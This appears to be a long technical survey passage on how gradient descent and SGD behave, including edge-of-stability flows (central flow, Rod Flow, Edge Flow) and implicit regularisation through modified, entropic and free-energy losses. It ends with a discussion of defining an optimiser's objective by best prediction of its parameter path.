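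No gradient flow, in any number of dimensions, can reproduce a cycle, because gradient flow on a function F lowers F for as long as it moves and so never returns to a point it has left. Gradient descent can cycle. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) uses the loss (θ² − 1)²/4, from the discussion of two stationary points, as a fully solvable example. The loss's minimum at θ = 1 has curvature 2, so the stability threshold is h = 1. For step sizes up to about 0.828, the loss falls at every step from any start that leads to a minimum. Between 0.828 and 1, such runs still converge, but the loss may rise along the way. Between 1 and √5 − 1, about 1.236, runs near the minimum settle into alternating between two points. Larger steps give stable cycles of 4, 8 and 16 points, and then chaos.

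With h = 1.1, the two points are 0.815 and 1.116, where the loss is 0.0283 and 0.0151 respectively. The curvature is 0.99 at the first and 2.74 at the second, on either side of 2/h = 1.82. A gradient flow in one parameter moves in one direction and settles, so over a long run its squared error is smallest if it settles halfway between the points, at 0.965. The predictive-fit criterion with gradient flow as its update rule would therefore select a function with a minimum at 0.965, where L has no minimum.

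Adding more corrections does not produce oscillation or divergence. Rosca and colleagues point out that on a quadratic loss with a minimum, every truncation of the series predicts that the loss falls steadily, because every term speeds up the decay. With hλ = 3, gradient descent doubles its distance from the minimum at each step. The first three partial sums of the predicted decay rate, multiplied by h, are 3, 7.5 and 16.5, so each correction makes the prediction worse.

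### The principal flow

Rosca and colleagues respond by summing part of the series before using it. Dropping the terms with third or higher derivatives of L, and adding up the rest as on the parabola, gives the principal flow:

dθ/dt = Σᵢ [ln(1 − hλᵢ)/(hλᵢ)]·(uᵢ·g)·uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λᵢ. In nearly flat directions the factor in square brackets is close to −1, which gives ordinary gradient flow.

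When hλ exceeds 1, the logarithm is complex:

ln(1 − hλ) = ln(hλ − 1) + iπ

The flow then leaves the real line. On the parabola with hλ = 1.5, it starts at 1, is at 0.707i halfway through the first step, and reaches −0.5 at the end. It avoids stopping at the minimum by going around it through the complex plane. The real part of the logarithm is negative when hλ is between 1 and 2 and positive when it is above 2, so the flow converges and diverges at the same step sizes as gradient descent. It is exact for every quadratic loss. Using −iπ or 3iπ instead of iπ would give other flows through the same gradient descent iterates.

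When every Hessian eigenvalue is below 1/h, the principal flow is real-valued but usually fails the symmetry test, in which case it has no modified loss. When an eigenvalue exceeds 1/h, the flow's position at the end of a step can have an imaginary part unless the loss is quadratic, and no term in the equation removes that part.

Rosca and colleagues tested the flow on three kinds of network. The first was a small fully connected network trained on random inputs and labels, on which they measured the distance between the parameters of gradient descent and those of each flow. The principal flow was the closest over a few steps, but its error grew over longer runs when the sharpness was above 2/h. They suspect the imaginary part is responsible.

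Next they trained a five-layer network with ten units per layer on the Iris data, a small set of flower measurements, until it reached the edge of stability. They restarted each flow at every gradient descent position and ran it for one step. The principal flow predicted the next parameters more accurately than the flow on L or on the modified loss. It also predicted increases in the loss, which the other two flows cannot do when the eigenvalues are positive.

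Computing every eigenvalue was too expensive for VGG, a much larger image classifier, so the test covered only the component of the gradient along the sharpest direction and assumed that the curvature stays fixed during the step. At hλ = 2, the flow on L predicts that this component shrinks to 0.135 of its previous value, and the flow on the modified loss predicts 0.018. The principal flow predicts −1, meaning the component changes sign but keeps its size. The principal flow matched the measured values best, though less well when the gradient was large. But with fixed curvature its prediction is 1 − hλ, which also follows directly from the gradient descent formula, so this test supports the quadratic approximation more than the flow.

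The dropped terms matter more as the sharpness grows. On the banana function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, the principal flow stopped following gradient descent when the sharpness was far above 2/h. Adding −(h²/12)∇³L[g,g], the third-derivative part of the second correction, made the flow follow the general course of the run again.

### How training stays at the edge

Third derivatives also explain why training does not diverge at the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues follow one training run of a Vision Transformer (an image model that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) on part of CIFAR-10, with squared-error loss and h = 0.01. The sharpness rises until it reaches 2/h = 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then start to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the oscillation grows until the loss goes up. The sharpness then drops below 200, the oscillation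 dies down, and the sharpness begins to rise again. From about step 3,600, a second eigenvalue is also at the threshold, and the parameters oscillate in two directions.

Their explanation builds on an argument that Damian, one of the paper's authors, had published with others in 2023. Let c be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction, S the sharpness and x the current displacement. Expanding the gradient around c gives

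g(c + xu) = g(c) + x·S·u + (x²/2)·∇S + …

The second term pushes the parameters back across the valley. It changes sign with x, so it cancels over two steps. The third term depends on x², so it does not cancel. It moves the centre towards lower sharpness, and moves it further when the oscillation is larger. When S is above 2/h, the oscillation grows, and this growth brings S back down. Why the sharpness rises is still unexplained.

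### The central flow

Cohen and colleagues average this movement over time instead of following each jump. With one oscillating direction, the average position follows the central flow:

dθ/dt = −(g + (σ²/2)·∇S)

Here σ² is the average of x². They do not fit it to data. Since the sharpness stays near 2/h in practice, they require the flow to hold it there, which leaves one possible value:

σ² = −2(∇S·g)/‖∇S‖²

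If following −g would lower the sharpness anyway, σ² is zero and the flow becomes gradient flow on L. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, σ² is replaced by a matrix Σ of variances and covariances, which is the solution to a small optimisation problem at each moment.

This choice of σ² removes the part of −g that would raise the sharpness. The central flow is therefore gradient flow on L, constrained to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/h. Equivalently, it is gradient flow on a function that equals L inside this region and infinity outside. Of the models for the edge of stability, the central flow comes closest to giving training a single objective.

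However, the constraint can exclude the global minima of L, which Barrett and Dherin's modified loss keeps. For L = (θ² − 1)²/4 with h = 1.1, the minimum at θ = 1 has curvature 2, which is above the limit of 2/h ≈ 1.82. Under the constraint, the lowest point is at θ = 0.969, on the boundary of the allowed region.

In the Vision Transformer run, the parameters of the central flow stayed close to those of gradient descent, while the flow on L moved steadily away. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillation in each direction, including a stretch where three eigenvalues were at the threshold. Its prediction for the average training loss, L plus the sum of the variances divided by h, closely matched the smoothed loss curve. Cohen and colleagues found similar agreement for several other architectures trained with squared-error loss.

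They also report that the central flow becomes less accurate as the step size grows. Higher-order terms can make it mispredict Σ slightly, and this error builds up over a long run. Large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate. These last two problems were more common with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than with squared error. Just after the sharpness reaches 2/h, the central flow is further from gradient descent than the flow on L is, because it starts lowering the sharpness before the real oscillation has grown large enough to do so.

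The central flow also adds no correction to gradient flow on L for a parabola with hλ = 1.5, because the sharpness is constant and below 2/h. Its solution therefore never changes sign.

### Rod Flow and its version for Adam

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, keep some of the detail that the central flow averages out. They treat two consecutive positions as the ends of a rod, with centre c and half-length vector δ. The sign of δ flips at nearly every step, but the flips do not affect the matrix δδᵀ, so a smooth equation can follow that matrix. They call its smooth version Σ.

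Let ḡ and H̄ be the averages of the gradient and the Hessian over the two ends c + δ and c − δ, and let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients there. If each step takes time h, the equations are

dc/dt = −ḡ − (h/2)·H̄ḡ

dΣ/dt = (h/4)(g₊g₊ᵀ + g₋g₋ᵀ) − (2/h)Σ

The first equation is the first correction from backward error analysis, applied to averaged gradients. The second comes from an exact formula for how δδᵀ changes in one step. Regis and Chewi leave out the correction for Σ, arguing that Σ settles quickly. This argument is weak in the oscillating direction, where the two terms nearly cancel and Σ changes slowly.

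On a parabola with the centre at the minimum, the rod shrinks when the sharpness λ is below 2/h and grows when it is above. With hλ = 1.9, gradient descent shortens the oscillation by 10% per step and Rod Flow by 9.3%. With hλ = 1.5, the reductions are 50% and 35%, so Rod Flow is much less accurate away from the threshold.

Regis and Chewi report that Rod Flow captures gradient descent better than the central flow on simple examples and about equally well on representative neural networks. In a test on a three-layer network, Rod Flow stayed at the edge of stability and much closer to gradient descent than the flow on L, whose sharpness kept rising. They designed Rod Flow for the later part of training, where the oscillation changes smoothly, not for the spikes that occur when the sharpness first reaches 2/h.

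People usually train neural networks with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its gradient. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, extend the rod to cover both the parameters and the averaged gradient, because the two oscillate together. They don't need a rod for the running average of the squared gradient, because squaring removes the changes of sign.

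Averaging past gradients raises the stability threshold, as it does for heavy-ball momentum. For methods that rescale each parameter's step, the sharpness after rescaling hovers at the threshold. This gives training a second way to stabilise, because a larger oscillation raises the average squared gradient, which shrinks the effective step and allows a higher sharpness.

Regis and Chewi tested versions of the model for eight optimisers: heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum, and two variants each of RMSProp, Adam and NAdam. In every case the rod flow followed the real parameters more accurately than the corresponding flow without oscillations.

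### Edge Flow

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, criticises both earlier models. The central flow is difficult to simulate and analyse because of its constraint, and the original Rod Flow does not reproduce the way the sharpness stabilises when it first reaches 2/h. Edge Flow uses a centre c, a unit vector u for the direction of the oscillation, and a number x for its size:

dc/dt = −½·(g(c + xu) + g(c − xu))

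du/dt = 2·(H(c) − (uᵀH(c)u)·I)·u

dx/dt = (S(c) − 2/h)·x

The second equation turns u towards the sharpest direction. The third makes the oscillation grow when the sharpness is above 2/h and shrink when it is below. The feedback between c and x brings the sharpness to this threshold, although no equation holds it there.

If x starts at zero, it stays at zero, and Edge Flow reduces to gradient flow on L. The model needs a small positive starting value for x, which represents the numerical noise that sets off the oscillation in a real run. A larger value makes the sharpness stabilise sooner. The central flow does not need this free parameter.

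Marion's example is another Vision Transformer trained with squared error on part of CIFAR-10, with h = 0.02 and a sharpness threshold of 100. Edge Flow reproduced the loss spikes and the rise and fall of the sharpness as it first reached the threshold. Small differences in the spikes remained, which Marion attributes to the finite steps used to simulate the equations. He reports that Edge Flow follows gradient descent at least as closely as the earlier models do over several architectures and losses.

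Simulating Edge Flow takes two gradients and one Hessian-vector product per numerical step, so the coarsest simulation takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent. Marion aimed for the simplest system that follows gradient descent locally and reproduces its main patterns, not one that passes through every position. His derivation ignores some higher-order interactions, and he notes that it does not apply to quadratic losses. The derivation also uses a single direction u, although several eigenvalues can be at the threshold at once.

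At any moment the centre moves down the gradient of the average of L at the two ends of the oscillation. However, this average also depends on x and u, which evolve by their own equations, so Edge Flow is not gradient flow on any fixed function of the parameters.

### The models on a two-point cycle

Gradient descent on the loss (θ² − 1)²/4 with h = 1.1 ends up alternating between two known points, so we can compare the resting states of these models with an exact answer. The table gives the midpoint of the two points and half the distance between them.

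| | Centre | Half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.9653 | 0.1508 |
| Gradient flow on L | 1 | 0 |
| Central flow | 0.9692 | 0.1421 |
| Rod Flow | 0.9653 | 0.1508 |
| Edge Flow | 0.9692 | 0.1421 |

Rod Flow is exact here. Once its centre and Σ stop changing, the gradients at the two ends are equal and opposite, and each is just large enough to carry the parameter to the other end in one step. The central flow and Edge Flow agree with each other because both put the centre where the sharpness is exactly 2/h. In the real cycle, the curvature at the midpoint is 1.795, slightly below 2/h = 1.818. The central flow predicts an average loss of 0.0193, compared with the true 0.0217.

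These errors are for a settled cycle in one parameter. They do not measure how well a model follows a network through the start of the oscillation, where the original Rod Flow does badly.

### One function behind two of the models

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive the central flow and a new rod flow from one function of two positions. They credit this function, the edge coupling, to Litman (2026):

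A(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2h)

Setting the edge coupling's derivative with respect to θ to zero gives θ′ = θ − hg(θ), so gradient descent moves from θ to θ′. Setting its derivative with respect to θ′ to zero gives θ = θ′ − hg(θ′), so gradient descent also moves from θ′ to θ. Both conditions hold only if θ and θ′ are the same stationary point or if gradient descent alternates between them. Two-point cycles are therefore stationary points of the edge coupling, just as the fixed points of gradient descent are stationary points of L.

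In terms of the centre c and half-displacement δ, half of the edge coupling is

Ψ(c, δ) = ½·(L(c + δ) + L(c − δ)) − ‖δ‖²/h

The new rod flow moves c downhill and δ uphill on Ψ. On a parabola with sharpness S, the slope of Ψ in δ is (S − 2/h)δ, so the oscillation grows exactly when S is above 2/h. Regis and Chewi say that this version corrects a subtle error in their first version and can follow gradient descent through the start of the oscillation.

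The central flow comes from the same function after replacing L by its quadratic approximation around c:

Ψ ≈ L(c) + ½·(the sum of the products of matching entries of H(c) − (2/h)I and Σ), with Σ = δδᵀ

Suppose we maximise this expression over all covariance matrices Σ. The maximum is L(c) in the stable region, where every eigenvalue of H is at most 2/h, and infinite outside it. The central flow is gradient flow on this maximum as a function of c. In this derivation Σ enforces the limit of 2/h on the eigenvalues, whereas in rod flow the oscillation follows its own equation and depends on its past values.

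In the new rod flow, Ψ determines the whole movement, but δ moves uphill on it. The flow is therefore not gradient flow on Ψ, and training does not minimise Ψ. The central flow does provide a function that training lowers, but it loses the history of the oscillation.

Regis and Chewi also use this approach to derive central flows for momentum methods. In one test on a fully connected network trained with AdamW (a variant of Adam) and a step size of 0.00001, both kinds of flow followed the real parameters more closely than the flow without oscillations did.

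### Which model is coarser

The models differ in how much of the movement they average out. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) separates the movement by writing the loss as G + εF. The minima of G form the floor of a steep valley, and the small term εF tilts the floor so the parameters drift along it.

When ε is small, gradient descent has three timescales. The parameters jump across the valley at every step, the sharpness and the size of the oscillation rise and fall over about 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley floor takes about 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε approaches zero, gradient descent on the slowest timescale approaches the central flow, which is gradient flow on F along the valley floor, constrained to sharpness at most 2/h.

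Berthier's smallest example has two parameters, x and y, and the loss G + εF, with G = ½(y + x)x² and F = −x − y. On the floor, x = 0, the sharpness is y, and the tilt εF pushes y upwards. With step size h = 0.3, y stops rising at 2/h, about 6.67. The slope of the loss in y is x²/2 − ε, so y can stay there only if x² averages 2ε. The oscillation in x therefore has a root-mean-square size of about 0.14 when ε = 0.01 and 0.014 when ε = 0.0001. The central flow leaves out this oscillation and the fluctuations of y, both of which shrink like √ε.

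The derivation matches terms of each order in ε but does not prove that the remaining error is small, and Berthier presents the result as a well-supported conjecture. The derivation also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/h. He notes that artificial examples can break this assumption, and the central flow's prediction then fails.

Both Berthier and the unifying paper by Regis and Chewi conclude that the central flow is a coarser description than rod flow. Rod flow averages out only the jump at every step, so it still shows the sharpness and the oscillation rising and falling. The central flow averages out those fluctuations as well. Regis and Chewi describe it as rod flow averaged over the time the oscillation takes to stabilise.

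### What each model is best at predicting

The best model depends on the purpose and is not always the finest one. The principal flow is the most accurate for predicting the next few positions on a nearly quadratic loss, and it is exact on a parabola. The central flow accurately predicts the average path over thousands of steps and depends only on the parameters. Predicting the spikes at the start of the oscillation requires Edge Flow or the corrected rod flow, which carry the size of the oscillation as a separate variable. While the sharpness is below 2/h, the flow on L is close, and the first correction improves it only slightly.

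The choice of target also affects which function, if any, the predictive-fit criterion selects. For L = (θ² − 1)²/4 with h = 1.1, the central flow's constrained loss has its minimum at 0.969, while L has its minimum at 1. The constrained loss predicts better as long as h stays at 1.1. If we then lower h to 0.5, gradient descent leaves the cycle and converges to 1. The constraint for h = 1.1 excludes that point, so predicting the effect of the change in step size requires L and the update rule, or a new constraint for the new h.

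## Mini-batch training, where every run is random

Full-batch gradient descent has only one possible run from each starting point. Most practitioners instead use mini-batches, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An epoch is one pass through all the batches.

Two batches and one parameter are enough to show what changes. Let the batch losses be

L₁ = (θ − 3)²/2 and L₂ = 3(θ + 1)²/2

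The stated loss L is the average of L₁ and L₂, θ² + 3, with its minimum at θ = 0. With h = 0.1, a step on L₁ moves θ from 0 to 0.3, and a step on L₂ moves it from 0 to −0.3. An autonomous flow has a single velocity at θ = 0, so it cannot make both moves. It also cannot follow a single run that steps on L₁ and then on L₂, because θ goes from 0 to 0.3 and then to −0.09, and an autonomous flow on a line never reverses direction.

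With millions of parameters, a run hardly ever returns to an earlier point, so we could draw a smooth curve through the points of a finished run and define a flow along it. But that flow would not help predict a second run from the same start, which would probably draw a different first batch and move in another direction. So we first have to decide whether to fit one run whose batches we know, the average of many runs, or the distribution that runs settle into.

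### A separate loss for each batch

Once we know which batch a step uses, nothing about the step is random. It is ordinary gradient descent on the batch loss Lₖ, so the matching procedure for a full-batch step applies unchanged. Rosca and Deisenroth write the result as gradient flow on

Lₖ + (h/4)‖gₖ‖²

where gₖ is the gradient of Lₖ. The error is of order h³ per step. In the example, the step on L₁ from θ = 0 reaches 0.300. In the same time, the flow on L₁ reaches 0.285 and the flow on its modified loss reaches 0.299.

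This fits a single run well, but the function changes at every step, and we can write down the sequence only if we already have the list of batches. Rosca and Deisenroth also describe several steps with one function, by letting it depend on the point θ₀ where those steps began. For a step on L₁ followed by a step on L₂, their formula gives

L + (h/2)‖g‖² − (h/2)·g₂(θ)·g₁(θ₀)

where L is the average of the two batch losses and g is its gradient. The dependence on θ₀ is what makes this a loss. The second step starts from a point that the first has already shifted, which adds h²H₂g₁ to the final position, where H₂ is the Hessian of L₂. In general, H₂g₁ is not the gradient of any function. If we hold g₁ fixed at its value at θ₀, however, it is the gradient of g₂·g₁(θ₀).

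From θ₀ = 0 with h = 0.1, the two steps end at −0.09 if L₁ comes first and at 0.03 if L₂ does. Gradient flow on the matching two-step loss ends at −0.071 and 0.024 respectively, while the flow on L stays at 0 in both cases. For n steps the error is again of order h³ if nh is small. Rosca and Deisenroth infer that SGD is biased toward regions where successive batches have aligned gradients, and leave the experimental test to later work.

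Momentum brings in earlier batches without any reference to a starting point. Suppose heavy-ball momentum starts with w = 0 and uses three batches in turn. To first order in h, its third step is gradient descent with step size h on

L₃ + βL₂ + β²L₁ + (h/2)·(β‖g₂‖² + 2β²g₁·g₂ + β²(1 + β)‖g₁‖²)

The influence of a past batch shrinks by a factor of β each step, and the correction contains a product of gradients from different batches. An exact loss for each step also exists if h times the largest curvature of every batch loss is at most (1 − √β)². Cattaneo and Shigida's full-batch argument still applies because it requires each step's Hessian to be symmetric but allows the loss to change between steps.

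### The average over the shufflings of an epoch

In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues looked for one function that describes the average epoch. They assumed that SGD uses each of m fixed batches exactly once per epoch, in random order. Expanding every gradient around the starting point θ gives the position after one epoch:

θ − mhg + h²·ΣHⱼgₖ + terms of order m³h³

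The sum runs over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. The term −mhg is the same for every batch order because the same gradients are added up each time, so an epoch has no randomness to first order in h.

The sum does depend on the order. To average it, pair each order with its reverse. Batch k comes before batch j in exactly one of the two, so the average is half the sum over all pairs of different batches:

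½(m²Hg − ΣHⱼgⱼ)

The flow on L, followed for time mh, already contains (m²h²/2)Hg. It lacks only −(h²/2)ΣHⱼgⱼ, which is −mh times the gradient of (h/4m)Σ‖gⱼ‖². The average run therefore follows gradient flow on

L + (h/4)·(mean of ‖gₖ‖² over the batches)

with an error of order m³h³ per epoch. The penalty splits into two parts:

(h/4)‖g‖² + (h/4)·(mean of ‖gₖ − g‖²)

The full-gradient part is the same penalty as in full-batch descent. The variance part measures how much the batch gradients differ, and it can move the minimum. In the example it is (h/4)(θ + 3)², which is smallest at θ = −3, where both batch gradients equal −6. It therefore pulls θ below 0, away from the minimum of L. If a network can fit every training example, all the batch gradients are zero at the global minima of L, so the modified loss keeps those minima.

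The table compares this prediction with actual SGD on the two batches. A coin toss sets the order of the batches in each epoch, and θ is recorded at the end of the epoch. The spread is the standard deviation of θ once the run has settled.

| h | Mean position | Spread | Minimum of the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0811 | 0.0773 | −0.0667 |
| 0.03 | −0.0230 | 0.0115 | −0.0217 |
| 0.01 | −0.0076 | 0.0022 | −0.0074 |

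The modified loss predicts the shift of the mean more accurately as h shrinks, and the shift also becomes easier to see in a single run. At h = 0.1 the spread across runs is almost as large as the shift, so one recorded position is weak evidence of the shift. At h = 0.01 the spread is less than a third of the shift. Within one epoch the bias and the random part are both of order h², but the bias adds up from epoch to epoch while the random parts partly cancel.

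Smith and colleagues also remove the random part at order h² by having SGD go through the batches once and then again in reverse. This has the same effect as averaging over all batch orders, so a single run follows the modified loss to the accuracy of the theorem.

The expansion requires mh to be small, and Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 32 an epoch has m ≈ 1,560 steps. At a step size of h = 1/64, mh is about 24, and the expansion is reliable only in directions where the curvature is far below 1/24.

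Practitioners had already found that changing the step size h and the batch size B by the same factor leaves test accuracy unchanged, and the formula explains why. For a large training set, averaging over both the composition and the order of the batches makes the variance part about (h/4B)·Γ, where Γ is the mean squared distance between single-example gradients and g. When this part dominates, changing h and B by the same factor leaves the penalty unchanged.

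### The explicit penalty in image classification

Smith and colleagues tested the theory in 2021 by adding (τ/4)‖gₖ‖² to each batch loss. They trained a Wide-ResNet, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32, a constant step size and no momentum. At a small step size of 1/512, the penalty clearly raised test accuracy and worked best with τ = 1/64, which was also the best step size without the penalty. The step size that gave the highest test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the highest training accuracy without the penalty, but the two were equal with it.

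They also changed the penalty without writing it into the loss. Their modified SGD takes n small steps of size h/n on each batch before moving to the next. To first order in h this matches ordinary SGD, noise included, but it divides the penalty by n. On a larger Wide-ResNet trained for 400 epochs, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% for n = 1 to 88.8% for n = 16, although the latter made 16 times as many updates. This is evidence against explanations that rely only on the size of the noise. But increasing n also lowered the largest stable step size, so the experiment changed more than the penalty.

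Neither experiment compares a predicted path with a real one. The explicit penalty also makes training unstable at a lower sharpness, a confounder that Cohen and colleagues identified. By their formula, the penalty lowers the sharpness limit from 1,024 to about 304 for full-batch steps with h = 1/512 and τ = 1/64. The gain in accuracy could come from that lower limit rather than from imitating a larger step size.

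### The entropic loss

In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) start with one batch and average over batches afterwards. They look for a function on which n steps of size h/n have the same effect as one step of size h on the batch loss. As n grows, the small steps approach gradient flow.

Their Theorem 1 holds for one fixed batch whose loss has a third derivative of size at most M. The step size can be a symmetric matrix, so the theorem covers methods that give each parameter its own step size. For an ordinary step size h, adding (h/4)‖gₖ‖² to the batch loss leaves an error of order h³ + h²/n, so for large n this is the familiar first correction.

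The theorem also gives a second term, ½h²·gₖᵀHₖgₖ, with a stated error of order h⁴ + h³M for large n. The h³M part of the error arises because the second correction usually isn't the gradient of any loss, so the second term can help only where third derivatives are small. The coefficient 1/2 also appears to be wrong. On a parabola, matching the exact logarithm requires 1/6, and with 1/2 the error remains of order h³. The paper's later results use only the first term.

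The entropic loss is the average of the corrected batch losses:

L + (h/4)·(expected value of ‖gₖ‖² over random batches)

For a fixed set of batches, this is the function Smith and colleagues derived, but the justification is different. Theorem 1 covers one step on one known batch, and the average over batches is introduced by definition. Averaging the losses is not the same as averaging the positions their flows reach. Suppose that in the two-batch example SGD picks a batch at random at every step, possibly repeating the previous one. With h = 0.1, each step takes the mean position from θ to θ − hg = 0.8θ, so the mean settles at 0. The entropic loss has its minimum at −0.067, so it does not describe the mean run in this case. A single run is even further from it, because it fluctuates around 0 with a spread of 0.51. The variance part is correct for shuffled epochs because SGD cannot reuse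 a batch until the next epoch.

Ziyin and colleagues tested where training ends, not the path it takes. In a network of ReLU units, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output and L unchanged, but it halves the first layer's gradient and doubles the next layer's. Among networks that differ only by this kind of rescaling, the expected squared gradient is therefore lowest when the two layers have gradients of equal size. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the gradients are balanced in this way at every local minimum of the entropic loss if there is no weight decay (a penalty on large weights). With weight decay, the minimum is a compromise between balanced gradients and balanced weights.

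In one experiment, a two-layer ReLU network was trained on MNIST images with labels generated by another network. The gradients became more balanced as the entropic term fell, but their balance had no clear relation to the training loss. In a run of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, cutting the step size at epoch 100 made the squared gradient rise, as we would expect if the larger step had been holding it down. A second cut at epoch 150 had little effect.

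The theory predicted sharpness less well. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network on labels with unequal noise, the sharpness first fell and then rose while the entropic term went down. In the final phase the sharpness and the entropic term rose together, which the first-order loss cannot explain. They attribute this phase to higher powers of h.

### Many ways to learn the identity

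*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) tests the entropic loss on a problem where its minima can be calculated. The task is to output the input x, with random noise added to the training labels. With one-dimensional data and two layers, the network computes w₂w₁x, and the average loss over all possible data is (w₁w₂ − 1)² + 1. The minima of this average loss form the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, as in Barrett and Dherin's two-parameter example.

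Full-batch descent on this loss stops once it reaches the hyperbola, but SGD keeps moving because label noise prevents the batch gradients from vanishing. In the experiments, SGD drifted along the curve and settled at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started. On the hyperbola, the mean squared gradient for single examples is 4(w₁² + w₂²), which is smallest at these two points.

Each example here is fresh and independent. The entropic loss failed on the two batches under this kind of sampling, but it succeeds here. A second calculation, using the force behind the central flow, explains why. Noise moves the parameters from side to side across the valley, which on average pushes them along −(σ²/2)∇S, where S = 2(w₁² + w₂²) is the sharpness and σ² is the variance of the sideways movement. For batches of one example, the gradient noise across the valley has variance 2S, and each step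 multiplies the existing displacement by 1 − hS. For small h, σ² therefore settles at about h, and the push is −(h/2)∇S, which is minus the gradient of the entropic term, h(w₁² + w₂²).

The two agree because the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, which may not be true in other problems. The two-batch example uses parabolas, whose sharpness is constant, so there is no such push and the mean stays at 0.

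Arditi and colleagues then moved to inputs with 16 dimensions and a residual network, in which each layer adds a learned change to its input:

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x

Setting both weight matrices to zero is the simplest way to learn the identity, but L is the same if the first layer scales a direction by a factor a and the second scales it by 1/a. When the label noise in that direction has variance v, the entropic term is proportional to a² + v/a², which is smallest at a = v^(1/4). Averaged over five runs, the factors learned by SGD closely followed this fourth-root law. Weight decay moved the factors towards 1 by about the amount the theory gives, without making the weights zero.

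They also replaced each weight matrix by a product, W = AB, which changes the entropic term without changing the functions the network can represent. The gradient for A contains B and the gradient for B contains A, so every batch gradient is zero when A and B are both zero. The entropic term is therefore zero there, and it is zero at no other solution. After 800,000 steps on equally noisy labels, the size of the learned changes relative to the input was 0.0016 in the factored network and 0.91 in the original.

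In two-dimensional tests, Arditi and colleagues found that the learned matrices were further from the prediction when the inputs and the label noise varied most along axes 45° apart than when those axes were aligned or perpendicular. The gap grew when the variation was more unequal. It remained when they cut the step size from 0.02 to 0.01 and 0.005, so missing higher powers of h are an unlikely explanation. They say they do not yet understand when minimising the entropic loss predicts what SGD learns.

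### A free energy for the final distribution

With a fixed step size, training often reaches a state in which the loss stays level while the parameters keep moving. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, propose an objective for this state that assigns a value to a whole distribution of parameters:

F = U − TS

The formula comes from thermodynamics. U is the average training loss over the distribution, and S is now the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. T is a temperature that should rise with the step size.

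They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at each of 28 fixed step sizes, drawing every batch of 128 images independently. They estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 parameter vectors along a run. The network's output depends only on the direction of its weight vector, so they fixed the vector's length to keep the effective step size constant during training.

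For each step size, Sadrtdinov and colleagues then chose the T that makes U − TS smaller at that step size than at the others. Because T is chosen to make the formula fit, the test is whether such a T exists and whether it rises with the step size. Both were true for a network too small to fit all the training images, at step sizes from 0.00018 to 0.01. They left out runs that had not settled and step sizes so large that the entropy had stopped growing. They found the same pattern with ResNet-18 and with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

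This test is weak because a suitable T exists and rises whenever U rises at an increasing rate with S across the step sizes. Distributions far from minimising F can therefore pass. Take a quadratic loss with curvature 1 in one direction and 10 in the other, and let the gradient noise variance equal the curvature in each direction. For small h, SGD settles with variance h/2 in both directions, and the fitted temperature is 2.75h, which rises with the step size as required. But among all distributions, U − TS is smallest when the variance in each direction equals T divided by the curvature, so the variance should be ten times as large in the flat direction as in the steep one. The evidence supports using F to rank the distributions that SGD reaches at different step sizes, but it does not show that SGD minimises F over all distributions.

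In a wider network, with enough parameters to fit every training image, the loss and entropy instead kept falling at small step sizes. The estimated temperature fell towards zero, which leaves the training loss as the only term in F. Sadrtdinov and colleagues explain that every batch gradient vanishes at the same minimum, so the noise dies out as training approaches it. The measurements only partly fit this explanation. The batch gradients shrank as roughly the 0.78 power of the full gradient's size, whereas the theory requires them to shrink in proportion to it. With fewer training images, the exponent rose towards 1.

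Sadrtdinov and colleagues claim no order of accuracy in h. They used plain SGD, varied only the step size, and warn that their entropy estimate may be biased in so many dimensions. Even an exact free energy would give only the fraction of time a settled run spends in each region, not where the run goes next. F takes a distribution as its input, so neither gradient descent nor gradient flow can get a direction for θ from it. Scoring F against a recorded path with the predictive-fit criterion would therefore require another rule for moving the parameters.

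## Best prediction as the test of what the objective is

Modified losses, sharpness limits and free energies each predict something about training, while L and the gradient descent rule generate the run. One way to choose between them is the predictive-fit criterion, under which the objective is whichever function best predicts the path of the parameters.

### The case for the criterion

We can apply the criterion without knowing what the programmer intended or supposing that an algorithm wants anything. Someone with a record of the parameters but not the code could still use the criterion.

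The criterion also helps explain why the step size affects where training ends. On the two-parameter loss L = (1 − ab)²/2, ‖g‖² equals 2(a² + b²)L, so the modified loss of Barrett and Dherin is

L·(1 + (h/2)(a² + b²))

The extra factor penalises large a² + b² while the error is still shrinking, and the penalty grows with h. This explains why the runs with larger steps ended at smaller a² + b². L cannot account for this difference because it does not contain h.

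Suppose one engineer adds the penalty (h/4)‖g‖² to the loss L and trains with tiny steps, while another trains on L alone with step size h. The first engineer's objective clearly includes the penalty. For small h the two runs follow almost the same path, so it seems arbitrary to leave the penalty out of the second engineer's objective.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar idea about minds in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires, and we don't need to find them written down inside it.

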